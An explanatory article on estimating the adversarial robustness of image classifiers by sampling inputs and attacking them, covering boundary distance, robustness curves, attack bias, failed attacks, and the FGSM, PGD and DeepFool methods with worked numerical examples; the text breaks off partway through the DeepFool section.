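# Cheap and strong adversarial attacks in Monte Carlo estimates of robustness

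## Distance to the decision boundary and how sampling estimates it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its prediction when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Neural networks that label images often lack it, so a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A common way to measure robustness is to draw a random sample of inputs, use an adversarial attack to search for the smallest change to each input that alters its predicted label, and average the sizes of those changes. This is a Monte Carlo method because it estimates an average from a random sample. A crude search overestimates robustness because it stops at a needlessly large change, but a thorough search needs so much computation that fewer inputs can be tested.

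### Classifiers, gradients and norms

A classifier is a function that maps an input, represented as a list of numbers, to a label. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score for each class from this list and predicts the class with the highest score. We write f(x) for the predicted label at input x.

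The gradient of a score with respect to the input lists how fast the score changes as each of the 3072 input values changes, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the network's weights to reduce a loss (a number that is large when the correct class has a low score). Most attacks keep the weights fixed and change the input to increase the loss. Computing the scores takes a forward pass through the network, and computing the gradient takes an additional backward pass. To compare attacks on equal terms, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add up these passes. The total number of passes an attack uses on one input is its attack cost.

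A norm measures the size of a perturbation, which is the list of changes to the input values. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image rise by 1/255, one step on the 8-bit colour scale, the L∞ size is about 0.004 and the L2 size is √3072/255, about 0.22. If only one value rises, by 0.22, the L2 size is the same but the L∞ size is 55 times as large. These two cases are the extremes. For an input with k values, the L2 size always lies between the L∞ size and √k times the L∞ size, as Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer note in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019).

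A distance to the decision boundary is meaningful only if the norm is stated. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) reports mean distances of 0.146 in L2 and 0.0052 in L∞ for the same CIFAR-10 network.

### Boundary distance and the robustness curve

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, make this exact: a point lies on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains two points with different predicted labels. The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

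d(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

(Strictly this is a greatest lower bound, because the top scores tie on the boundary itself. Nothing practical hangs on the difference.)

The distance has a closed form for a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and the sign of the result determines the label. Göpfert and colleagues derive the L2 distance as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ and the L∞ distance as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With weights 3 and 4, and an input where w·x + b = 10, the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away in L2 and 10/7, about 1.43, away in L∞. The gradient of w·x + b is w at every input, so a single gradient is enough to find the shortest path to the boundary. In a deep network, the boundary is curved and the gradient varies with the input, and no such formula exists.

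A whole model needs a summary over the data. The mean of d(x) is one. Robust accuracy at size ε is another: the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Robust accuracy involves the true label and boundary distance does not, so they disagree about inputs that the model misclassifies from the start. Göpfert and colleagues draw separate curves for the two cases. Siedel and colleagues plot a misclassified input at distance 0, and under that convention robust accuracy at ε is simply the share of inputs with d(x) > ε. This share, plotted against ε, is the robustness curve R(ε). It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls towards zero. (Some authors plot the complement, which rises.)

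The mean boundary distance is the area under the robustness curve. Take a single input with d(x) = 1.2. Its own curve has height 1 up to ε = 1.2 and height 0 from there on, so the area is 1.2. R(ε) is the average of such steps over all inputs, and the area under an average of curves equals the average of their areas. In symbols, with E for the average over the data and 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

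E[d(x)] = E[ ∫₀^∞ 1{d(x) > ε} dε ] = ∫₀^∞ R(ε) dε

The mean distance and the robust accuracy at one perturbation size can each miss differences that the other shows. Siedel and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that is robust to just below ε on every input with one that has no robustness. Both have a robust accuracy of 0% at ε, but their mean distances differ. Conversely, a few very robust inputs can raise the mean while most inputs are close to the boundary. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) compare subgroups of a dataset by the share of inputs whose distance exceeds a threshold. They prefer this share to the average distance because it better suits questions about attacks and noise. To avoid picking a threshold, they then take the area under the curve of share against threshold for each subgroup, which by the identity above is the mean distance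 again (with misclassified inputs at 0).

The robust-accuracy curves of real models do cross. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked several CIFAR-10 networks at three L∞ sizes. At 1/255, a network trained on attacked inputs had a robust accuracy of 62%, compared with 57% for a network trained with a specially designed robust loss. The first network fell behind the second at 4/255, with 32% against 43%, and at 8/255, with 8% against 27%. They also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that twelve gave results for only one perturbation size. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, still fixes one size per norm, and Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from its L2 reference size shifts 17 defended CIFAR-10 models by at least five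 places.

The choice of summary statistic matters less when the distances are close together. For simplicity, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses the mean distance as its main measure. The distances in that paper are so tightly concentrated that the mean is close to the median, which is the largest perturbation size at which the network is 50% robust.

### The estimator and the sign of its error

If boundary distances were easy to compute, an evaluator would draw n inputs at random, compute d(x) for each and take the average. In practice an attack stands in for the exact computation. Let a(x) be the attack distance, the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation that the attack finds at x. The Monte Carlo estimate of the mean is then

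(1/n) · [a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … + a(xₙ)]

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains an early version of this formula that averages over the training points. It compares the result with the average size of the change that would turn a training point into one of the opposite class. A classifier counts as not robust when its average attack distance is far below that figure.

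Attacks differ in how many steps they take and in what they search for. A single-step attack computes one gradient and moves the input once in the direction it gives, while an iterative attack recomputes the gradient and moves the input many times. A fixed-budget attack accepts any perturbation that changes the label and stays within a size the evaluator sets in advance, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

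The typical sampling error in the average of n random draws is the standard deviation of the attack distances divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a hundred inputs give an error of about 0.05, and halving that error takes four hundred. The formula does not include the number of values in each input, which is why sampling is usable for images. Burfitt and colleagues contrast sampling with laying a grid over the input space, where a hundred points per axis makes 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

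d(x) is hard to compute exactly because its definition calls for a search over every possible perturbation, and for a deep network the label-changing inputs around x form an irregular, non-convex set. A local search can settle on one part of the boundary while a nearer part lies in another direction. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a linear function, and finding the nearest label change is a routine optimisation problem. But a hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 10³⁰, and large networks have far more units. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) write the exact problem as a system of either-or conditions, one per unit, and describe it as typically intractable. They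 then search only the region around x in which no unit switches.

That shortcut searches only some of the candidates, so it can miss the smallest one, but it cannot return anything smaller. The whole method relies on this property, which holds for every attack. If an attack ends at a point x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), then x′ − x is one of the perturbations over which d(x) takes the minimum, so a(x) ≥ d(x). This is true however the attack reached x′, even if its gradients were poor, and one forward pass at x′ confirms the label. DeepFool, a popular iterative attack, stops as soon as it has crossed into another class. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, stress that this guarantees a valid perturbation but not the smallest one.

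The inequality assumes that the attack and the definition allow the same perturbations. Image values must stay between 0 and 1. Brau and colleagues drop this restriction for mathematical convenience and note that the minimum distance without it is a lower bound on the minimum distance with it. An attack that goes outside the range may therefore return a distance smaller than the true distance for valid images.

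So the error of an attack has a known sign. Attack bias, the average of a(x) − d(x), is never negative. The robustness curve that an evaluator draws from attack distances lies on or above the true one at every ε, and an attack can only estimate robust accuracy from above. If two attacks run on the same input, the smaller of their distances is still an upper bound and at least as close to the truth, which is why Siedel and colleagues run two and keep the smaller result. (Certification methods approach from below: they look for a distance within which no perturbation changes the label.)

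The upper bound holds for each input, and so for the average over the sample. But the sample average can fall below the true mean distance over all data, because the sample may happen to contain too many fragile inputs. The total error combines attack bias with sampling error, and a larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

### Sampling inputs, starting points and noise

"Sampling" refers to three different procedures in work on robustness, and each calls for its own arithmetic.

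To describe robustness across the data as a whole, an evaluator samples inputs and takes the average of their distances (or the median, or the share above ε). An attack can also use random restarts, which repeat the search for one input x from new random points near it. The evaluator should then take the minimum of the distances found for that input. If three restarts on one image end at distances of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.9, the attack distance is 1.2. Their average, 1.5, would still be an upper bound, but a looser one. Restarts don't reduce the sampling error, because ten restarts on one image still use only one draw from the data.

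The failure probability at an input is the chance that random noise changes the prediction there, and it is estimated by the proportion of sampled noisy copies whose label changes. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) works with the complement, the probability that the prediction survives the noise. In that paper's formulation, adversarial robustness depends only on whether this probability is below one. Zero label changes in ten thousand noisy copies is good evidence that the failure probability is low, but the decision boundary may still be close, since the nearest region with another label may be too thin for random draws to hit. The 2015 analysis found a large gap between robustness to random noise and adversarial robustness on real data.

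Random sampling and adversarial attacks can also be combined. Burfitt and colleagues draw random points in small boxes around the training images, run a single-step attack on each point, and record the share of points for which the attack finds a label change within ε. The sampling only selects the inputs to attack. Because a failed attack counts as "not within ε", the recorded share is a lower bound on the true share. They say the quality of this bound depends on the reliability of the attack and the Monte Carlo error.

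### Inputs on which the attack finds nothing

The estimator needs a distance for every input, but attacks sometimes fail to return one. A fixed-budget attack may reach its limit without changing the label. An attack may also stall because the gradient gives it no direction, even though label-changing perturbations exist nearby, a problem called gradient masking. When an attack fails, d(x) is unknown and may still be within the search limit.

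Averaging distance only over the inputs where an attack succeeds biases the estimate, because failures do not fall on inputs at random. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports such an average, reasonably noting that distortion makes no sense for a failure. But in networks trained long past their best point, Burfitt and colleagues found that the further an input lay from the boundary, the more likely its gradient was to vanish, often to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. A weak attack is therefore more likely to fail on distant inputs, and excluding them lowers the average.

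Five invented inputs show the effect. Both attacks search up to a perturbation size of 4, and the strong attack comes closer to the true distance than the weak one on every input.

| | Boundary distance | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Input 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Input 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Input 4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | none |
| Input 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | none |
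| Mean without failures | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Mean with failures set to 4 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| Median with failures ranked last | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Share above 1.5 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Share above 2.5 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

If its failures are excluded, the weak attack has a mean distance of 1.17, compared with 1.60 for the strong attack, so it appears to be the better of the two. Worse, 1.17 is below the true mean of 1.50. The estimate is therefore no longer an upper bound, which was the only certain thing about its error.

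The same defect affects the "adversarial severity" that Bastani and colleagues measure, which is the mean distance among inputs whose distance is at most ε. In the example, the true severity at ε = 3 is 1.50, but the weak attack would put it at 1.17. Their companion statistic, the frequency of inputs within ε, avoids this problem because a missed perturbation can only lower it. They regard frequency as typically the more important of the two, but their reason is that a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time.

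Substituting a distance for each failed attack works only if the distance is well chosen. In their plots, Siedel and colleagues place an image without a successful attack at the largest distance found for any image. Applied to the weak attack alone, this would put inputs 4 and 5 at 1.7 and give a mean of 1.38, still below the true mean. It is safer to substitute the search limit, which is 4 in the example. This gives 2.30, an upper bound on the mean boundary distance when each distance is capped at 4. That capped mean is the area under the robustness curve from 0 to 4. Anyone who reports the estimate has to report the limit too, because a limit of 10 would have given 4.70.

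Distance estimates are cleaner when the attack never fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attack without a size limit should eventually succeed on every input, if only by turning it into a real example of another class. For such attacks, the paper recommends reporting the mean or median distance. If the evaluator imposes a limit, any adversarial example beyond it counts as a failure, and the report should state the limit. When an attack fails, the distance to the nearest image in the dataset with a different predicted label is always a valid upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. This bound is usually very loose, and a few such values can dominate a mean.

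The median needs no substitute distance for failed attacks, provided that failures are ranked above every distance found. In the example, it is 1.2 for the strong attack and 1.7 for the weak one, which is the correct order. Counting only the weak attack's three successes would give a median of 1.1 and reverse the order again. The median also requires the attack to succeed on more than half of the inputs. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses median distances to compare attacks, and two of the older attacks in its comparison did not always find enough label changes for an overall score.

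The robustness curve still works in that case. For any ε up to the search limit, a failure counts as a distance above ε, so the weak attack's curve levels off at 40% and the failures remain visible. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes how some studies report the success rate at one perturbation size and others report the median perturbation, which readers cannot meaningfully compare. A full curve solves this problem because it gives both figures. The success rate is the curve's height at the given size, and the median is the size at which the curve crosses 50%.

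## What a single-step attack measures

The best-known single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They wanted a fast way to generate adversarial examples for training, because the optimisation methods of the time were too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM was not designed to measure distance, so using it for that requires an extra search.

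### The fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, the sum of each input change multiplied by the matching entry of g. FGSM picks the δ that makes this sum as large as possible while no value changes by more than ε. Under that limit each value can move independently of the others, so the best choice moves every value by the full ε, up where its entry of g is positive and down where it is negative:

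x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. For images, a final step clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

Under an L2 limit, moving one value leaves less room for the others. The best step is then proportional to the gradient, with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

With g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the L∞ step is (0.1, −0.1) and should raise the loss by 0.7. The L2 step is (0.06, −0.08) and should raise it by 0.5. The L2 version has several names, including Fast Gradient Method in *What's in the box?!* (2021) and Fast Gradient L2 in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

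The evaluator must also choose a label for the loss. If the network already misclassifies an input, a step that raises the loss for the true label tends to push the input deeper into the wrong class. An evaluator who wants to measure the distance to the decision boundary should therefore use the predicted label f(x).

A small step can have a large effect because it changes thousands of values at once. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear score over k values whose weights have average magnitude m. An L∞ step of size ε shifts that score by εmk. For a CIFAR-10 image (k = 3,072) and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 12m, or twelve times the effect of changing one value of average weight across its full range.

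### From success or failure to a distance

At a fixed ε, FGSM produces one perturbed image, and one forward pass shows whether the predicted label has changed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of MNIST handwritten digits perturbed with ε = 0.25, so its robust accuracy at 0.25 is at most 10.6%. For a single image, a successful attack proves only that the distance to the decision boundary is at most 0.25, and a failed attack proves nothing about that distance. Siedel and colleagues point out that a successful FGSM step always uses the full ε, so it gives a poor estimate of the distance. For example, an image whose label would have changed at 0.05 still counts as a success at 0.25.

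To get a distance, the evaluator keeps the direction fixed and varies the step length. *Foolbox*, a software package of attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), implements FGSM this way. It computes the gradient g once, then searches for the smallest t at which x + t · sign(g) has a different label from x. A second attack in the package searches along g itself. Rescaling g to length 1 first makes no difference, because the candidate points still lie on the same line.

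The quickest search is bisection, which starts from a step long enough to change the label and repeatedly halves the interval between the longest step known to fail and the shortest known to succeed. This works well if the label changes only once along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the class scores for one MNIST image and found that the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches, which suits bisection. If the line leaves the original class, re-enters it and leaves again, bisection may settle on the later exit. The result is still an upper bound, but a scan from short steps to long ones could find a smaller one.

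Both searches test only points on one line, so shortening a successful FGSM step may still miss the smallest perturbation, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The line may also never cross the decision boundary. *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an input whose gradient points past the region with the other label, so that no step length succeeds, although a step in a slightly different direction would.

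A set of fixed sizes can stand in for the search if only the average over the data matters. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, ran FGSM at ten L∞ sizes from 0 to 0.3 on a classifier of phishing websites. Accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.30. They took the area under the accuracy curve and divided it by 0.3, which gave 0.62. Multiplying back gives 0.19, and by the area identity this is roughly the mean attack distance when each distance is capped at 0.3 and misclassified inputs count as 0. (It assumes that no label changes back at a larger size.)

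In the same experiment, an iterative attack looked weaker than FGSM, leaving accuracy at about 0.72 for ε = 0.3. The iterative attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.1 from the original input, while FGSM changed every feature by up to 0.3. This is a simpler explanation than the one Rajhans and Khawarey give, which is based on how the attack's limits interact with feature scaling.

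### What it costs

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and the forward pass also gives the predicted label. Bisection then takes one forward pass to check the longest step and one for each halving. If the search runs from 0 to 1, ten halvings locate the label change to within 1/1024. The attack then takes 12 forward passes and 1 backward pass per input, or 13 in total, compared with 3 for FGSM at one fixed step size.

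A plain scan at the same resolution could take 1024 forward passes. A compromise is to scan twenty evenly spaced lengths and then bisect the first interval in which the label changes. Six halvings bring the resolution below 0.001, for a total of 28 passes. This catches most early exits from the original class that bisection alone would skip, although it can still miss an exit and re-entry between two neighbouring lengths.

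### Why the result is exact for a linear model

For a linear classifier with two classes and no limits on the input values, the single step finds the nearest boundary point. The proof compares what any perturbation must achieve with what the single step achieves.

Let m = |w·x + b| be the margin. A perturbation δ can change the label only if it moves the score by at least m, so |w·δ| ≥ m. Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on that movement:

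|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1. The two inequalities together imply that ‖δ‖_p ≥ m/‖w‖_q for every perturbation δ that changes the label, so the boundary distance is at least m/‖w‖_q.

The single step reaches this limit in both the L∞ and L2 norms, so the attack distance a(x) equals d(x). Raising the loss shrinks the margin, so the gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of w or −w, whichever moves the score towards zero. An L∞ step of size t along the sign of that gradient reduces the margin by t‖w‖₁ and meets the boundary at t = m/‖w‖₁. An L2 step of size t along the gradient reduces the margin by t‖w‖₂ and meets the boundary at t = m/‖w‖₂. In the earlier example with weights 3 and 4, the L2 step of (−1.2, −1.6) and the L∞ step of about (−1.43, −1.43) each bring the score to zero.

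*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same distances geometrically, by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. In the L∞ norm the ball is a hypercube, which touches the boundary at a corner determined by the signs of the weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis that gives the nearest boundary point in closed form for every ℓ_p norm with p ≥ 1.

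Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model, for which the attack is exact. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. No other L∞ attack of that size could have caused more errors.

The formula fails when pixel limits block part of the step it calls for. For example, a linear model with weights 3 and 4 and a constant of −1 gives the input (0.9, 0.2) a margin of 2.5. The formula gives an L2 distance of 0.5, but the step would lower the second value to −0.2. If that value has to stop at 0, the first must fall to 1/3, and the perturbation has size 0.60. The search still finds this point if it clips every candidate and measures the size after clipping, because the clipped step is still the best one allowed for a linear model.

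With three or more classes, the single step can overestimate the distance to the boundary even if every score is linear. The usual training loss depends on all the scores, so its gradient blends the directions towards the other classes. Suppose that, at the origin, two other classes each score 1 below the predicted class, and that the first gap shrinks by 1 per unit of x₁ and the second by 1 per unit of x₂. The boundary distance is 1, along either axis. The gradient points diagonally between the axes, so the L2 search returns 1.41.

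### How curvature breaks it

Suppose now that the label changes where x₁ + 2x₂² reaches 1, and that the input is the origin. The gradient of this expression is (1, 4x₂), which is (1, 0) at the origin, so the single step changes only x₁. It crosses the boundary at (1, 0), giving an L2 distance of 1.00.

A nearer boundary point exists. On the boundary, x₂² = (1 − x₁)/2, so the squared distance from the origin is x₁² + (1 − x₁)/2. This is smallest where its derivative, 2x₁ − 1/2, equals zero, at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = ±0.612. The squared distance there is 0.0625 + 0.375 = 0.4375, so the distance is 0.661. The single step overestimates this distance by 51%.

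The error arises because the gradient describes only how fast the expression changes at the starting point. The effect of moving along x₂ grows with the square of the move, so it is negligible for tiny moves and the gradient entry for x₂ is zero. Even a step along x₂, at right angles to the gradient, would reach the boundary at 0.707, a shorter distance than the single-step attack finds.

Replacing the 2 with a general coefficient c shows how much curvature it takes for the single step to overestimate the distance. The single-step estimate is 1.00 for every c, because the gradient at the origin does not depend on c. For c of at least 0.5, the true distance is √(1/c − 1/(4c²)).

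| Coefficient c | Single-step distance | Boundary distance | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.866 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.661 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.312 | 220% |

Up to c = 0.5, the single step is exact despite the curvature. The boundary at (1, 0) bends towards the input, but less tightly than the circle of radius 1 around the input, so no boundary point lies inside that circle. Above 0.5, the boundary enters the circle and the error grows without limit. If c is negative, the boundary bends away from the input and the single step is also exact. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) makes the same distinction for a fixed direction, where crossing a boundary that curves towards the input takes a smaller perturbation than crossing a flat one.

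The table also shows why single-step distances can mislead when comparing models. Its four rows could be four classifiers that get the same score under the attack, although the last is less than a third as robust as the first. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) derives a related result for networks. Its estimate of how far a perturbation can move the output includes both the size of the gradient and a curvature term that grows with the square of the perturbation size. So if two models have equally small gradients at the data, the one with less curvature is more robust.

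### Random starts

A random start moves the input slightly before the attack computes its gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version called R+FGSM. It changes each input value by α up or down at random, computes one gradient at the new point, and takes a sign step of size ε − α, so the total L∞ change is at most ε.

The curved example shows how this can help. In the L∞ norm the boundary distance of the origin is 0.5, at the points (0.5, ±0.5), since 0.5 + 2 · 0.25 = 1. Plain FGSM still moves only along x₁ and first changes the label at ε = 1.00, twice the true distance. Let α be half of ε. After the random step, x₂ and its gradient entry are both nonzero, and the sign step pushes x₂ further out. If the random step raised x₁, the attack ends at (ε, ±ε) and changes the label at ε = 0.5, the true distance. If it lowered x₁, the attack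 ends at (0, ±ε) and succeeds at ε = 0.71.

On a linear model with many input values, the same random step has little effect because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel. If α is half of ε, the attack needs about twice the perturbation size that FGSM needs for the same effect. A random start therefore helps only where the gradient at the original input is a poor guide to how the loss changes nearby.

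Tramèr and colleagues found that the random step did help on ordinary image classifiers. They tested 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a variant of the single step that moves towards the class the network considers least likely, using an L∞ size of 16/256. The random step raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0% on one standard network, from 60.2% to 70.5% on a second and from 50.7% to 56.3% on a third. Half of each perturbation was random, so the gain is hard to explain without curvature close to the data. They similarly conclude that the loss is generally less smooth near data points.

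Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, examine another variant, which starts from a random point anywhere within the L∞ limit and clips the result back to that limit. They prove that its perturbations are on average no larger in L2 norm than those of FGSM. At the usual step size of 1.25ε, the perturbations are about 11% smaller. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, and they argue that the variant helps in training more for this reason than because of its randomness.

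A random start complicates the search for a distance. If α is a fixed fraction of ε, changing ε moves the starting point, so each size tried needs a new gradient. If α is instead fixed in advance, the search needs only one gradient, computed at the shifted point, and varies only the second step. Each random restart still requires another gradient and another search.

### When one step is enough

FGSM finds the best perturbation within ε if the gradient is constant throughout that region, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note. A constant direction is enough, because the step doesn't use the gradient's length. A two-class ReLU network meets this condition as long as no unit switches on or off within the region.

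Gradient alignment measures how close a network is to linear around an input. It is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at the input and the gradient at a random point up to ε away in each value. It equals 1 for a linear model and is close to 0 when the gradients are nearly at right angles. In one CIFAR-10 network with an alignment of up to about 0.95, a many-step attack never raised the average loss more than 5% above the level FGSM reached.

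Alignment depends on the size of the region. In the curved example, alignment at the origin is 0.98 for ε = 0.1 but 0.72 for ε = 0.5. From the first value, an evaluator can correctly infer that a single step is reliable for perturbations of up to 0.1, but no perturbation that small changes the label. The evaluator cannot infer the 51% error at the boundary from that value. Measuring distances therefore requires checking alignment at the scale of those distances.

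Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that training on adversarial examples greatly reduces the curvature of the loss and makes a network behave more linearly. Single-step distances should therefore be more accurate on such networks than on ordinary ones. Networks trained only on single-step attacks can be an exception, because the loss of some of them becomes sharply curved near the data.

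## How iterative attacks find closer boundary points, and what they cost

An iterative attack can turn towards a nearer part of the boundary where the boundary curves, while a single-step attack keeps its first direction. Each turn requires at least two more passes, which do not guarantee a smaller distance because the result also depends on where the attack starts and what it does after the label first changes.

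### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. The evaluator sets the largest perturbation size ε and a step length α, and PGD looks for the highest loss within ε of the input. In the L∞ norm it works as follows:

1. Start at the input x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α according to the sign of its gradient entry.
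4. Clip every value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

In one line, with L for the loss and Π for the clipping in step 4:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

The projection Π replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. In the L2 norm, the step has length α along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. FGSM is a single step of length ε from the input.

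Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses for each image were close together, without outliers. The end points were far apart, though, with perturbations at nearly 90° to each other. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, and agreement with that gradient weakened as the perturbation size grew. This makes single-step distances less reliable on robust models, where the boundary is far away and the initial gradient is least informative.

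Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the similar losses across many starting points that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. The similar losses show that the search is consistent, but a comparison with the true maximum would be stronger evidence.

The step length needs tuning. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried six step lengths from ε down to ε/75 on several models. On average, ε/10 worked best in L∞ and ε/4 in L2, and they then used 150 steps per run. The number of steps varies between studies. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports a range of 7 to 100 in the work of Mądry and colleagues.

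The curved boundary from the previous section, x₁ + 2x₂² = 1, illustrates how the starting point and the number of steps affect an iterative attack. The input is the origin, and the nearest boundary points, (0.25, ±0.612), are 0.661 away in L2. The gradient, (1, 4x₂), has no x₂ component on the x₁ axis, so PGD started exactly at the origin never leaves that axis. It fails for any ε below 1.00 no matter how many steps it takes, just as the single-step attack does.

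If PGD starts at (0, 0.01) instead, each step increases x₂, and the increase gets larger as x₂ grows. With ε = 0.67 and steps of ε/4, the attack first moves along the axis to the edge of the allowed circle, then moves around the circle and changes the label after about twenty steps. A ten-step run from the same start would fail, and the evaluator would count the input as robust at 0.67.

### Two ways to get a distance from PGD

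Like FGSM at a fixed ε, PGD shows only whether the attack succeeded. An evaluator can again bisect over ε to get a distance, but must rerun PGD for each value because the projection changes the path.

A run of 100 steps takes 201 passes, two per step plus one forward pass to check the final label. One run at the largest size and ten halvings take 2,211 passes, compared with 13 for the single-step search at the same resolution. Successful runs can stop at the first label change, which saves some passes. A robustness curve at a few fixed sizes doesn't need bisection, but the five sizes Croce and Hein used still take 1,500 passes per input for each starting point. They note that an input that is not robust at ε is not robust at any larger size either, so the evaluator can skip the runs at larger sizes.

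Bisection is less reliable with PGD than on a fixed line that crosses the boundary once. It rules out all smaller perturbations whenever a run fails, but PGD can fail even when a smaller perturbation would work. Suppose the boundary distance is 0.70 and PGD fails at 0.75. The search then tries only sizes above 0.75, so that one failure makes the estimate too large.

A method that needs less computation removes the limit on perturbation size, takes small steps from the input and stops when the label first changes. One run estimates the distance to the decision boundary, using two passes through the model per step. This estimate has two sources of error.

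The first is overshoot. The last step crosses the boundary, so the end point can be up to one step further from the input than the crossing. On the x₁ axis of the example, an attack with steps of 0.3 passes through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and stops at 1.2, although the label changes at 1.00. Shorter steps reduce the overshoot but need more passes. With steps of 0.01, the attack needs about 100 steps, or 200 passes, to cover the same distance. It is better to bisect the last step, or the line from the end point back to the input, which takes about ten forward passes.

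The second is the path itself, which may not lead to the nearest boundary point, however short the steps are. Suppose the attack starts at (0, 0.01) and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, so it never overshoots. Its path is x₂ = 0.01 · e^(4x₁), which meets the boundary at about (0.84, 0.285). That point is 0.885 from the origin, 34% farther than the nearest boundary point. Starting at (0, 0.1) instead gives a distance of 0.683, which is only 3% too large. Most of the error therefore depends on the size of the first nudge, which is arbitrary.

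### DeepFool and SuperDeepFool

DeepFool was an early attack designed to find small perturbations without a size limit. It applies the exact formula for linear classifiers again and again. Let m(x) be the margin at x, the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest other score, which falls to zero at the boundary. With two classes, the L2 update is

x_{t+1} = x_t − m(x_t) · ∇m(x_t) / ‖∇m(x_t)‖₂²

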